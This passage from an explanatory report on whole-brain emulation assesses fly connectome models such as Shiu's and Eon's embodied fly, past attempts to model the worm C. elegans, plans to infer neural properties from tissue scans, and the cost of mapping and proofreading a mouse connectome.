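|---|---|---|
| Responds to sugar | 10 | 10 |
| Triggers feeding, among known sugar neurons | 10 | 8 |
| Is needed for feeding on sugar | 5 | 3 |
| Lifts the proboscis when switched on, or doesn't | 106 | 101 |
| Is needed for the response to water | 6 | 5 |
| Is not needed for the response to water | 5 | 4 |

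The sugar results in the first three rows had already been published when the team built the model. The other three rows are stronger evidence because they come from new experiments. The most surprising success also comes from new experiments, and concerns taste neurons that carry the receptor Ir94e. Earlier work had suggested that these neurons attract flies to weak salt. The model predicted that they would suppress feeding, and that a strong sugar signal would overcome this effect but not bitterness. Tests in living flies confirmed these predictions.

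The grooming tests used a separate circuit. When something touches a fly's antennae, sensory neurons there trigger a cleaning movement of the front legs. Given only these sensory neurons and the neurons that leave the brain, the model identified the main cell types that earlier experiments had found in between. It also predicted that one group of antennal neurons, with 103 synapses onto a grooming neuron, would activate it strongly, while a second group, with 78 synapses onto the same neuron, would not. The direct connections alone would not suggest such a difference, but calcium imaging confirmed it. In the model, three inhibitory neurons block the second group. The team had not yet tested this explanation in flies.

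The model's overall score of 91% is somewhat inflated, because most of the 106 cell types in the light experiment have no effect on the proboscis. Answering "no" every time would have scored 92 out of 106, or 87%. The model scored 95% on this experiment and found 10 of the 14 cell types that do lift the proboscis. Shiu and colleagues put its accuracy at 84% when this experiment is left out, which is a better guide to how it does on hard questions.

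A control experiment shows that the wiring matters, at least for one circuit. With the real weights, activating the sugar neurons made MN9 fire in every run. When the team shuffled the weights among the connections, MN9 fired in only 1 run of 100. The fish project still has to make this comparison with its own map.

The tests activated only a small part of the model brain. Even with the sugar neurons firing 200 times a second, only 455 of the 127,400 model neurons responded, or about 0.4%. Schons describes the model's firing rates and rhythms as in line with those of real flies, but Shiu and colleagues warn that their model's absolute firing rates are unlikely to be accurate. Their evidence is mostly about which neurons respond and which ones matter, and it is good evidence on those questions.

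### Eon's fly gets a body

In March 2026, Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu is head of engineering, connected this brain to a virtual body. In the company's video, the virtual fly follows taste cues towards slices of banana, stops to clean off imaginary dust, then walks on and eats. The company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains how the parts fit together.

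Two parts come from the connectome, the main one being the Shiu model and the other an existing model of the fly's visual system. The visual model passes its activity to the Shiu model, but Eon calls that activity somewhat "decorative" because it barely affects what the fly does. The body is NeuroMechFly, a published physics model with 87 joints, which its makers built from an X-ray scan of a real fly. Brain and body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds, which Eon concedes may be too slow for some behaviours.

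The connectome does not cover the control of the legs. Eon reads the activity of a handful of the more than one thousand descending neurons and uses it to direct the body. Two of these neurons steer, one sets the forward speed, and others start grooming. The team set by hand how strongly each of them affects movement and how strongly each event in the virtual world excites the senses. Software controllers trained to walk by imitating real flies then work out the leg movements.

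Eon compares this to predicting where a car will go from its steering wheel and pedals, without simulating the engine. That is reasonable for a demonstration, but an emulation also has to simulate what produces the movement, and for a walking fly much of that is in the nerve cord. The wiring accounts for whether touching the antennae leads to a grooming signal and whether sugar leads to a feeding signal, and the Shiu model reproduced both responses before it had a body.

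Eon called the result an upload and said that the Shiu model had predicted motor behaviour "at 95% accuracy", as quoted in Human Progress' *The first multi behavior brain upload*. That score comes from the light experiment. The overall score was 91%, and the more telling one was 84%. Eon is far more careful in its technical account, where it says that learning and internal states such as hunger are largely missing, and that the fly does not prove that structure alone is enough to recover an animal's behaviour.

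### Upload, stunt or progress?

The sharpest criticism of Eon's announcement came two weeks later, when Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington posted a "digital sphinx", a simulated worm connectome that walks in a virtual fly's body. The team had used deep reinforcement learning, which rewards a network for doing better at a task, to train a separate network to translate the worm's signals into fly leg movements. Since a simulated worm brain can be made to walk like a fly, a convincing walk is no evidence that the brain driving it is a fly's.

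Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus says in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that any random network attached to the body in this way might walk. The article says that Eon also used deep reinforcement learning to join its parts, but Eon describes controllers trained by imitation and links chosen by hand. Either way, the criticism applies to the walking, because the gait came from training. It applies much less to feeding and grooming, where the Shiu model has independent support.

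The release of the male map in September prompted many amateur demonstrations, in which virtual flies played the video games Beat Saber and Doom and controlled a robot. The neuroscientist Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked for the code behind them and found that most of those with available code did not run a full loop from the senses to movement. The Beat Saber fly's creator said that it was overtrained on a single track, couldn't play others and made little use of what it saw. Other projects attached a flexible trained network to the connectome, or trained the connectome's own connections until the task worked. Mineault concludes that in these projects "the connectome is beside the point", and that nobody has uploaded a fly.

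Responding to critics in the spring, Shiu conceded to The Transmitter that Eon's fly is not a full copy and that "digital twin" or "embodied model" might be a better name, but said part of the purpose was to show that such work is no longer science fiction. Eon also argues that a working loop makes the remaining problems concrete. For example, connecting a descending neuron to a leg requires deciding how each change in the neuron's firing affects the leg, and trying to do this shows which measurements are missing.

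There is some evidence that real wiring helps even when most of the behavior comes from training. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used the whole fly connectome as the controller of a simulated body and trained it by reinforcement learning. It learned to move with less practice than the other networks they tried. This suggests the wiring suits the task, but an emulated brain that needs training to walk doesn't show that its builders have copied how the fly walks.

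Eon's fly is progress in engineering, but Mineault's complaint about the later demonstrations is also right. They offer no new evidence that a model is accurate. There are no agreed pass marks, so the verdicts below are judgements.

| Model | Activity | Response to intervention | Behaviour in a body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shiu and colleagues | Partial: selected neurons respond as predicted, but firing rates are unreliable | Good for feeding and grooming, largely untested elsewhere | Not tested, as it has no body |
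| Eon Systems | No new evidence | No new evidence | A few behaviours shown, with a trained gait |
| Digital sphinx | Fails as a fly, since the wiring is a worm's | Fails for the same reason | Walks, which shows how little walking proves |

### What the fly models still lack

Computing power is not in short supply. One simulated second of the Shiu model takes about five minutes on a single processor thread. Wang, Theilman and colleagues fitted the model onto 12 brain-inspired chips, where it ran orders of magnitude faster (*Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, 2025).

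The largest gap is in recordings. According to Schons, no experiment has captured the firing of every neuron in any adult animal's brain. Shiu and colleagues did their new taste imaging one cell type at a time, at less than one frame a second. A whole-brain recording would show which neurons are active when the fly is doing nothing, and modellers could replace the assumption that neurons are silent with measured values. Without such a recording, they can't run the activity test on most of the brain.

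The Shiu model also cannot learn, because its weights never change. The hundredth taste of sugar has the same effect as the first. Real flies form long-term memories, and Bates and colleagues found that brain regions for learning and navigation supervise the circuits that control movement. The wiring map does not contain the rules by which synapses change, so those have to be worked out separately.

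Chemical modulation has already caused the model to make a clear error. Real flies need a neuron type called Usnea to feed normally, but the model predicts that silencing it has no effect. Shiu and colleagues suspected that Usnea works through neuropeptides, small signalling proteins that can act beyond the synapse. When they suppressed a gene that Usnea needs to make neuropeptides, the flies behaved as if Usnea had been silenced. The map shows Usnea's synapses correctly, but the neuron's most important signal may not depend on them.

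Hunger and thirst pose the same problem on a larger scale. The team kept flies without water for three hours before testing their response to it, and let them drink their fill before testing certain responses to sugar. The model has no variable for thirst. A modeller can imitate thirst by making the water-sensing neurons fire faster, but that effect is set by hand rather than produced by the model. One fair test would give the same drop of water to thirsty and satisfied flies. A model with no internal state has to give the same response for both, so it must be wrong about at least one of them.

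To pass convincingly, the model would need to do well on more than feeding. It should predict the effects of interventions on behaviours that its builders did not use for tuning, and the test should include enough positive cases that always answering "no" would score poorly. Its leg movements should come from a simulated nerve cord, not from a separately trained walking controller. It should also clearly outperform the same model with shuffled wiring. Three wiring maps now exist, so the builders could tune the model on one fly's wiring and test it unchanged on another's, which the fish project cannot yet do. They would have to allow for the different shares of synapses that each map captures.

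### The gate to mammals

The decision to spend about $1 billion on a mouse emulation has to wait for a fly emulation. The mouse emulation would use methods that have not yet worked on anything smaller.

Success with either the fly or the zebrafish could justify that decision. The zebrafish offers recordings of whole-brain activity and a vertebrate brain, while the fly offers better maps and far more intervention experiments. If one success is enough, the mouse project can go ahead as soon as either emulation passes its tests. Suppose, for illustration, that the fly would pass in year 6 and the zebrafish in year 8. A one-year delay to the fly would then delay the mouse by one year, but a five-year delay would delay it by only two, because the zebrafish would pass in year 8.

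This protection has limits. Synapse strengths and the effects of chemicals can't be read from the wiring, so both projects have to guess them, and the same ignorance could stall both. Also, if funders require both animals to pass, the gate opens in year max(F, Z), and any delay to the slower animal delays the gate by the same amount.

A false pass is worse than a delay. Suppose the fly emulation needs until year 8 to pass its tests, but funders see an impressive video in year 5 and accept it as a pass. The fly teams disband, the mouse project begins, and in year 12 its builders discover that the method never worked. The fly work resumes and takes the three years it still needed, so the emulation passes in year 15, seven years later than if everyone had waited. Some of the mouse work, such as the wiring map, would still be useful, but much of the money would be gone, and funders would be harder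 to persuade a second time.

Having two routes also makes this mistake more likely. If each animal independently had a 10% chance of a false pass, the chance of at least one false pass would be 1 − 0.9², or 19%. A funder can reduce the risk cheaply by asking for the shuffled-wiring test before paying for a mouse. A hundred one-second runs of a model like Shiu's, at five minutes of computing per simulated second, would take a little over eight hours on one processor thread.

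## Predicting what neurons do from their structure and molecules

Microscopes can film only about a million of a mouse's 70 million neurons at once, so the builders of a mouse emulation will have to predict the behaviour of the other 69 million from dead tissue. A fly emulation could pass its tests without its builders making such predictions, because they could fit it to recordings and to experiments on other flies.

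The work consists mostly of measuring small electrical responses and then finding the same synapses under a microscope, many thousands of times. Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics*, argue that such datasets don't fit the incentives of single laboratories and need a purpose-built organisation. The worm *C. elegans* has a wiring map but lacked such datasets when it was made, and the map alone has not been enough to predict what the worm's neurons do.

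### Forty years with the worm's wiring

Biologists have had a map of the worm's 300 or so neurons since 1986, yet no faithful emulation exists. The magazine Asterisk describes the attempts. Two researchers modelled the worm's crawling in 1991, and two more ambitious plans in the late 1990s came to nothing. In 2004, a team at Hiroshima University released a virtual worm that responded to a poke on the head. The team didn't know the electrical properties of the connections, so it used machine learning to find values for them that produced the right response.

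The open-source project OpenWorm began in 2011 and has made little progress towards a whole-brain simulation in the past ten years. Also in 2011, David Dalrymple was starting a project at MIT to probe living worms with light. He wrote that it would be extremely surprising if the problem were still open in 2020, but abandoned his project a year after writing that.

These teams lacked several kinds of data. The map did not show how strong each synapse was or whether it excited or inhibited. Researchers could measure such properties by patch clamping, which involves sealing a fine glass electrode onto a cell, but only on about three neurons at a time. The teams also lacked recordings of the whole nervous system, which are still missing today. Zanichelli and colleagues found no worm dataset that covers 90% of the neurons. One of the larger datasets, from about 60 moving worms, covers about 150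 neurons in the head.

The map also left out the worm's more than 300 neuropeptides, which can carry signals without synapses. UKRI's *First wireless map of worm's nervous system revealed* describes the network they form as denser and less centralised than the wiring, with different hubs. This network also links parts of the nervous system that the wiring leaves isolated. None of the worm simulations that Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed includes neuropeptides.

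Modellers can't simply fill these gaps by pooling data from different worms, because up to 40–50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two individuals of the same age and sex, even though the worm is known for its uniformity.

### What today's worm models do

The most complete model is probably BAAIWorm, published in 2024. It represents 136 neurons in fine detail, with 14 types of ion channel (the pores that carry current into and out of a cell), and connects them to a virtual body with 96 muscles. The virtual worm crawls towards food in a realistic zigzag, and its movement changes the sensory signals it receives.

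That is impressive, but the model covers only 136 neurons, 45% of the worm's nervous system, and reproduces only one behaviour, the zigzag. The builders checked five model neurons against patch-clamp recordings and assigned values to the others by functional group. They then adjusted the synapses until the correlations between neurons matched calcium imaging, with a mean squared error of 0.076. The square root of that gives a typical error of about 0.28, which is fairly large for correlations that run from −1 to 1. The fitting was not strictly constrained by which transmitter each neuron uses, so some synapses may excite where they should inhibit, or the reverse, and still help produce the right correlations.

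Newer models cover smaller parts of the problem. *A data-driven biophysical network model* (2025) focuses on the premotor neurons, which control whether the worm crawls forwards or backwards, and feeds them input from more than a hundred other neurons. The model switches direction at seemingly random moments, as real worms do. For the published version, *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, the modellers also stimulated the core neurons one at a time to compare the responses with those of living worms.

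*Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics* (2026) predicts a worm's movements from neural recordings left out of the training data. Because each experiment records only some of the neurons, the modellers gave up on learning how all of them interact and treated each neuron as independent of the others once the worm's behaviour is known. The resulting model is useful for predicting and steering movement, but it is a simulation by the definitions used here.

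Relying on more recordings alone would require far more worms. Simeon and colleagues trained their activity-predicting networks on 284 worms. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that these networks would need about 8,400 worms to forecast 180 time steps (roughly two minutes, at 0.7 seconds a step) instead of 20. The same strategy cannot work for a mouse, because nobody can record a whole mouse brain even once.

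### Does the wiring predict the signals?

In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), a Princeton team used light to activate the worm's head neurons one at a time and filmed how the others responded. The atlas covers 23,433 pairs of neurons, two-thirds of the possible pairs in the head, and averages responses from 113 worms. Neurons with a direct synapse between them were more likely to respond to each other, but the team could not predict the whole pattern from the connectome. Some neurons responded without any wired connection to the stimulated cell, and these responses decreased in mutant worms that could not release neuropeptides in the normal way.

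*A functional connectivity atlas of C. elegans measured by neural activation* reports that simulations based on the measured responses predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than its anatomy did.

A later model makes the connectome look much better. *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans* describes a linear model fitted to the stimulation data. In simplified form, it is

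x(t+1) = W x(t) + u(t) + noise

Here x(t) lists the activity of all the neurons at time t, u(t) is the stimulation, and each entry of W is the influence of one neuron on another. The modellers allowed an influence between two neurons only where the connectome has a connection.

Under this restriction, a signal can still reach neurons several connections away. Suppose A excites B with a weight of 0.5, and B excites C with a weight of 0.4. One unit of activity in A raises C's activity by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 two steps later, although A has no synapse onto C. Comparing each response only with the direct connections misses these indirect effects.

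The model was trained on part of the stimulation data and predicted the rest, including responses between neurons with no direct synapse. It did poorly when the modellers scrambled the connectome or removed the restriction, according to The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery*. This is good evidence that most signals in the worm travel along the connections in the connectome. Matthew Creamer, one of the modellers, cautions that neuropeptides may still be very important for individual connections.

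The result doesn't solve the mouse problem, because the connectome specified only which weights could exist, and the modellers needed recordings to find their values. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*, published in 2026, still calls the exact relationship between the worm's wiring, activity and behaviour unresolved.

### Stimulating every neuron

*Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (Boyden and Körding, 2025) proposes collecting the missing data from the worm. Experimenters would activate neurons singly and in groups, record how all the others respond, and build a model from these measurements. They would then expand the same worm's tissue, map its wiring and molecules, and look for rules that connect a neuron's molecules to its responses. To test a rule, they would delete an ion channel from the model, edit the same channel out of a living worm, and compare the two.

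*Connectomes*, a 2026 review, describes the goal of such work as an "effectome", a map of how strongly neurons influence one another. Only intervention can reveal these strengths, but the connectome narrows the search by ruling out most direct connections.

Stimulating 300 neurons one at a time takes 300 trials, but testing how a neuron combines two inputs requires stimulating them in pairs. There are 300 × 299 / 2 = 44,850 pairs, and at 30 seconds a pair, one pass would take about 374 hours. A worm tolerates only a few hours of imaging in its life, so the experimenters would have to divide the work among many worms and account for the differences between them. A similar proposal from 2023 assumed thousands of hours of experiments. The mapping is also difficult because the worm's tough outer layer keeps out many of the labels used in expansion microscopy.

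Rules learned in the worm may not carry over to mammals such as mice, because many worm neurons use smoothly varying voltages instead of spikes. The method might carry over, but researchers would have to repeat the measurements on mammalian cells.

### From an image to an equation

Kording and colleagues compare the inference step to a compiler, the software that turns a programmer's code into instructions a machine can run. Their compiler would turn images of tissue into the numbers a brain simulation needs. Nobody has built it yet, but the steps are clear enough.

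Experimenters first stimulate a neuron or synapse in living tissue and measure the electrical response, then repeat the measurement under other conditions, such as with a drug that blocks one kind of receptor. They then fix the same tissue, label its molecules, image it, and find the cells and synapses they measured. Each match gives one training example that pairs a cell's or synapse's structure and molecules with its electrical behaviour.

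| Measured in the fixed tissue | What it should predict |
|---|---|
| Size of the synapse, types and positions of its receptors | Strength and duration of the response to one spike |
| Proteins that release transmitter | How reliably the synapse responds, and how the response changes during a burst |
| Shape of the cell, types and positions of its ion channels | How much input makes the cell fire, and how fast |
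| Receptors for neuromodulators and neuropeptides | How all of the above change with the animal's chemical state |

Next, a machine-learning program looks for the relationship. Write s for the measured structure, c for the conditions and θ for the electrical properties. The program learns a probability distribution

p(θ | s, c)

and training adjusts it to give high probability to the values of θ that the experimenters measured. It predicts a range because similar-looking synapses can behave differently. An honest range is useful to a modeller, who can run the simulation with several values from it and see whether the result changes.

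The test has to use animals that weren't in the training data. Synapses from one animal share fixing and staining, so a program tested on the animal it was trained on could score well by relying on quirks of that preparation. The test should also check the program's ranges. If it gives 90% ranges for 1,000 new synapses, about 900 of the measured values should fall inside them.

Kording and colleagues also want harder tests, agreed on before anyone sees the results. For synapses, the program should predict the effects of drugs that were absent from its training. For cells, its predictions should hold for new cell types and for drugs that alter ion channels. For circuits, a simulation built from its predictions should predict how activity changes when experimenters stimulate particular neurons. Nobody knows whether small errors in billions of synapses average out or build up, so a program could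 do well on synapses and still fail on circuits.

Results for individual parts are encouraging. In 2021, Holler and colleagues recorded from connected neurons in slices of mouse cortex, then examined the same synapses by electron microscopy. Larger synapses were reliably stronger. In mammals, gene activity also helps predict how a neuron fires.

But no existing dataset is good enough to train the whole system. The largest mouse datasets that combine activity and wiring lack the molecular labels, the electrical measurements or the interventions. Kording and colleagues think that useful predictions would require measurements from hundreds of classes of synapse and cell, under several conditions each. For example, 100 measurements of each combination of 300 classes and 5 conditions would come to 150,000 paired measurements. One workstation making ten a day would need 41 years, which is why the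 plan depends on automated stimulation and imaging.

The bottleneck is recording from living neurons. According to rough figures collected by Kording and colleagues, a dollar bought about a hundred times as much expansion imaging in 2024 as in 2015, while the scale of electrical recordings doubles only about every seven years.

They suggest testing the method early on the retina, because experimenters can control the light entering it and record the spikes it sends out. They accept that the programme fails if the method doesn't work even there. Discovering such a failure in the retina would certainly take fewer resources than discovering it in a mouse brain.

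### Which molecules to measure

Nobody has a definitive list of the molecules to measure, and a wrong list could waste an entire brain scan. Receptors are the strongest candidates. A synapse that looks normal in an electron microscope image may transmit nothing because it lacks the right receptors. Such silent synapses appear to be common in mice. Ion channels come next, since they determine when a cell fires. The worm results suggest adding the receptors for neuropeptides.

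The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung has suggested a much easier possibility. If there are only a few hundred types of neuron, and all neurons of a type behave alike, then a neuron's shape alone might be enough to identify its type and predict its behavior. Dalrymple, known as Davidad, doubts this in the 2023 discussion *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, because much of what an animal remembers may lie in the relative numbers of receptors at individual synapses, which may differ between neurons of the same type. Dalrymple expects at least dozens of membrane proteins to matter. He puts the chance that they will be a blocker at about 70%, and the chance that glia, the non-neuronal cells of the brain, will be one at about 30%.

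A good training set would help settle which labels scans need to include. Researchers could train the same program with and without a given label and compare its predictions for new animals. If the predictions are no worse without the label, later scans can leave it out.

Some of the information needed to predict what a neuron does may be missing from preserved tissue. Small chemical changes can switch a protein on or off, and Kording and colleagues warn that current labels may miss these changes or that the changes may disappear after death. A count of receptors also doesn't show how well they were working.

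### Synapses that change

The inference described so far mainly concerns fast signalling, a neuron's response to input within milliseconds. Plasticity changes those responses. Some changes fade within seconds, such as the weakening of a synapse that has used up its transmitter in a burst, and simple equations already fit this short-term plasticity well. Learning depends on changes that last hours, days or longer, which are much harder to model.

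A common model of learning uses the timing of spikes. If the sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving one, the synapse gets stronger, and if it fires shortly after, the synapse gets weaker:

Δw / w = +A e^(−Δt/τ) if the sending neuron fires first

Δw / w = −B e^(−Δt/τ) if the receiving neuron fires first

Here w is the synapse's strength, Δt is the time between the two spikes, A and B set the size of the change, and τ sets how quickly the effect fades as the gap grows. Suppose A is 1%, τ is 20 milliseconds and the sending neuron fires 10 milliseconds first. Each pairing then strengthens the synapse by about 0.6%. After 60 pairings, which could take a minute, the synapse is 44% stronger, while a model with fixed synapses still has the old value.

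A model with fixed synapses can match an animal well in a short test of reflexes, then match it less and less as the animal learns. Worms, for example, can learn to approach a smell they have encountered with food, but the model worm would respond to the smell as it did before training. A mouse learns all the time, so the mismatch would affect far more of its behaviour.

The spike-timing rule is too simple, because the effect of a pair of spikes on a synapse also depends on how often the neurons fire and whether they fire in bursts. Better rules are hard to get from dead tissue, because a scan shows how strong a synapse had become but not how it would change after the next experience. Experimenters have to follow living synapses for hours or days, and the relevant molecules are hard to observe.

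It makes sense to schedule fast signalling and plasticity as separate deliverables. A mouse emulation could attempt short tests with a working model of fast signalling, but one that has to learn would also need a model of plasticity. Zanichelli and colleagues left long-term plasticity out of both scenarios in their computing estimates, and acknowledge that the resulting emulations could not form new memories.

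### Copying a brain without understanding it

All of this assumes that builders can reproduce a brain's behaviour by copying its parts, without knowing what the circuits are for. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes disputes this in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023). He associates the opposing view with Davidad and the economist Robin Hanson, but says he may be misreading them.

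In *The Age of Em*, Hanson argues that brains evolved to process signals, and that a reliable signal processor has to keep its signals fairly separate from the many other physical processes around them. Engineers should therefore be able to copy the signal-carrying parts and ignore the rest, as they have done with artificial ears and eyes. If they copy what every cell does with its signals, they have copied what the brain does. Hanson expects scientists to understand the cells well enough "within a millennium at the most", a limit too loose to be much help in planning for the 2040s.

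Davidad argues that thinking must depend on membranes and synapses, which would exclude most of the cell's machinery, including gene regulation, from the model. People react quickly, so individual neurons must respond faster still. In that time, chemicals can diffuse across the gap at a synapse but not much further, so everything else must be electrical. Electrical activity depends on membranes because voltage differences exist across them.

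The argument works well for a quick decision. It works less well for learning, which can take hours, and several of Byrnes's examples exploit that weakness:

- An animal that feels sick a few hours after eating a new food learns to avoid it, but not if the sickness comes within minutes. In the neurons involved, the food's taste starts chemical processes that last for three and eight hours. An experimenter who looked only at the previous few seconds could make no sense of these cells.
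- Some neurons may store information through lasting changes in gene activity. Byrnes doesn't think this is the main basis of human learning, but doubts that a model can ignore it.
- Many receptors don't open an ion channel directly. They start chains of reactions inside the cell that can alter almost anything about it, over almost any period.
- Glial cells in the brain's daily clock change their gene activity over hours and influence when an animal is active.

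Other examples involve unusual neurons and synapses. During suckling, oxytocin neurons fire together in bursts every few minutes. Researchers took decades to find out how, and the explanation involved chemicals released from dendrites, the branches that normally receive signals. The thalamus, a relay centre deep in the brain, has synapses that join three neurons instead of two, and one of the three sends its output through a dendrite. If such exceptions are common, cataloguing the brain's parts may take as much work as understanding its circuits.

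Byrnes's last two examples, both about track record, are the worm and a group of about thirty neurons in crustaceans that drives rhythmic stomach movements. Researchers have had the crustacean circuit's wiring for decades and still can't fully explain how it works.

The argument behind these examples is that when a simulation disagrees with the data, researchers who don't know what the circuit does have few clues about why. Knowing its function would help them tell whether a missing detail matters and perhaps find a substitute for it. Anders Sandberg has a related fear that a project could get stuck endlessly adjusting parameters, with good fits hiding a bad model.

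The compiler plan partly answers this objection, because its builders can check each synapse and cell against its own recordings and find a faulty part without knowing the circuit's purpose. Davidad also suggests testing the method on small lumps of human neurons grown in a dish. Researchers could record a whole lump while it is alive, scan it, and see whether a model built from the scan reproduces the recorded activity. But these checks can reveal only the effects that experimenters thought to test. For example, a ten-minute recording won't reveal a chemical memory that lasts eight hours.

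Byrnes seems right that builders will need some understanding, at least to choose the conditions and timescales for the measurements. The examples are weaker evidence that they must understand the whole brain first. The crustacean neurons are hard to explain, but explaining a circuit is a different task from reproducing it, and researchers have rarely had the molecular data needed to test copying fairly.

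One reply to Byrnes proposes avoiding the problem by training an artificial network to imitate an animal from very detailed recordings of its behaviour. That might produce a convincing virtual mouse, but it would be a simulation. Both sides agree on getting a human connectome, with as much other data as possible. Byrnes would then work out how the brain functions and, if the scan lacked something essential, go back and measure it.

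### If the inference is late

A delay at this milestone would not be obvious at first, because mapping can continue in the meantime. New, larger connectomes would keep appearing, and biologists would learn a great deal from them, but nobody could turn them into working mouse models. More microscopes wouldn't help, because the shortage is of measurements that pair a neuron's structure and molecules with its activity in living tissue.

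Maps made in the meantime may also lack molecules that later prove necessary. With the invented durations from the start (6 years for the mouse map, 9 for the inference and 4 for building), the emulation is due in year 13. If the inference turns out in year 9 to need a receptor that nobody labelled, a second map takes until year 15 and building takes until year 19. The emulation is then finished six years late, even though the first map and the inference were both completed on time.

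Waiting until year 9 to start the map would also mean finishing in year 19, so mapping early risks money but no time. If the early map has an even chance of being good enough, the average finish is year 16. A funder who can afford a possible second map should start early. Labeling a small block of mouse brain with every plausible marker first would be sensible, because that costs far less than repeating the whole scan.

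If a receptor wasn't labelled, modellers might still be able to build a generic emulation by measuring that receptor in other mice and using the average for each type of cell. Averages wouldn't be enough for a person-specific emulation if the person's memories depend on how many receptors sit at individual synapses. The original brain would already have been sliced, so modellers could measure the missing receptors only if those molecules had survived in the stored tissue.

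## Mapping the wiring of a whole mouse brain

The closest thing to a mouse connectome is a map of one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain, which the MICrONS consortium published in April 2025. The researchers used an imaging system to record a mouse's neurons while it watched short video clips, then reconstructed the wiring of the same piece of brain (Princeton University, 2025).

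The MICrONS Consortium filmed about 75,000 neurons over 14 sessions in six days and mapped a block of brain tissue containing more than 200,000 cells. According to Neuroscience News' *World’s Most Detailed Brain Map Built From a Grain of Brain Tissue*, the block contains 523 million synapses and 4 kilometres of axon, the thin fibre that carries a neuron's output.

Most of this wiring is still uncorrected. By January 2025, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, people had proofread about 1,700 axons, from less than 2% of the block's neurons. Those axons make just over 500,000 verified connections to cell bodies in the block, or about one for every thousand synapses the software detected. Even perfect proofreading would leave gaps, because many axons enter the block from cell bodies elsewhere in the brain, which the map doesn't cover.

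### Wellcome's estimate from 2023

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated what mapping a whole mouse connectome would take. According to Schons's summary, 20 electron microscopes would run continuously for about five years and produce some 500 petabytes of images. Imaging would cost $200–300 million and proofreading another $7–21 billion, and the project could last up to 17 years. E11 Bio (2024), a nonprofit that develops mapping tools, adapted the estimate and included two years and $800 million for aligning the images and tracing them automatically.

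The five-year estimate for imaging assumes that the microscopes perform well. The fastest models split their electron beam into 91 smaller ones and can capture 3.6 billion voxels (three-dimensional pixels) a second in bursts. Zanichelli and colleagues put the real rate at 100–200 million a second once downtime and sample changes are included. A whole mouse brain contains about 500 million billion voxels at a resolution of 10 nanometres, so 20 microscopes would need four years at the higher rate and eight at the lower.

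Preparing the tissue could be harder than photographing it. *The mind of a mouse*, a 2020 commentary, lists two problems that largely don't arise with a cubic millimetre: staining nearly a cubic centimetre of brain evenly, and slicing it without losing any. If the stain doesn't reach the middle, the software can't detect the cell membranes there, and a lost slice cuts every axon that ran through it. Storage is less worrying because compression can already shrink electron microscope images 128-fold without harming the tracing, which would reduce 500 petabytes to about 4.

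Proofreading takes up most of the budget. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* estimates that proofreading a whole mouse brain would take about 100,000 person-years. The first whole fly brain took an estimated 33 person-years, according to UKRI's *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain*.

Wellcome's estimate of 100,000 person-years comes to about 2.6 hours for each of the mouse's 70 million neurons, far below the 40 hours that proofreaders need for a typical pyramidal cell, the main type of neuron in the cortex. The mix of cells explains most of the difference. About 52 million of the neurons are in the cerebellum, where most cells are small, and only 8.6 million are in the neocortex. If each neocortical neuron took 40 hours and all the others took none, the total would be about 190,000 person-years, within a factor of two of Wellcome's estimate.

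### PATHFINDER and the shape of a neuron

Google's PATHFINDER software is designed to reduce the proofreading. It divides the images into fragments of neurons, then works out the possible ways to join them. For each candidate, a separate neural network processes a larger region and scores whether the resulting shape could be a real neuron. The network learned the usual shapes of neurons, including their branching patterns and curvature, from thousands of reconstructions that people had checked. PATHFINDER can therefore reject many bad joins that a proofreader would otherwise have to find.

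Its developers tested it on all the axons in one volume of mouse cortex. It made about a tenth as many errors as the best earlier method, and they calculated that proofreading a whole mouse brain would go up to 84 times faster than earlier estimates had assumed. Nobody has proofread a whole mouse brain this way, so the 84-fold figure is a projection from a small sample. The images were also of high quality, and missing slices and other imaging defects cause many of the errors that people have to correct. Zanichelli and colleagues want to see the gain repeated on other datasets.

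*AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping* (Januszewski and Rieger, 2026) describes a second AI model, trained on 1,795 real axons to generate artificial ones. Human experts couldn't tell its fragments from real ones. When artificial shapes made up 10% of PATHFINDER's training data, its error rate fell by another 4.4%, mainly because it joined fewer fragments from different neurons.

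General-purpose AI models might take over some of the remaining corrections. *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models on Synapse and Neuron Proofreading in Connectomics* (2026) tests such models, which handle both images and text, on sites that expert proofreaders had edited and on matched controls. The mouse images cover only 2.5 micrometres, so they test local judgement, whereas PATHFINDER's advantage comes from examining the shape of a much longer stretch of neuron.

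### What proofreading would cost now

Schons estimates that proofreading a rodent neuron costs about $1,000. At that price, proofreading 70 million neurons would cost $70 billion, and an 80-fold saving would cut that to roughly $0.9 billion. Wellcome's range of $7–21 billion implies a much lower starting cost of $100–300 per neuron.

| Starting cost per neuron | Whole brain | After an 80-fold saving |
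|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $70 billion | $0.9 billion |
| $300 | $21 billion | $260 million |
| $100 | $7 billion | $90 million |

The last two rows are probably too optimistic, because they apply PATHFINDER's saving to a baseline that PATHFINDER's developers don't seem to have used. Schons reports that proofreading with PATHFINDER covers about 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour. At that rate, a brain of 450 cubic millimetres would take 6.7 million hours, or about 3,700 person-years at 1,800 hours a year. Januszewski and Rieger calculate that 4.4% fewer errors would save 157 person-years on a whole mouse brain, which implies a similar total of about 3,600 person-years (157 / 0.044).

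That is a 28-fold reduction from Wellcome's estimate of 100,000 person-years. An 84-fold reduction would require an original estimate of about 300,000 person-years.

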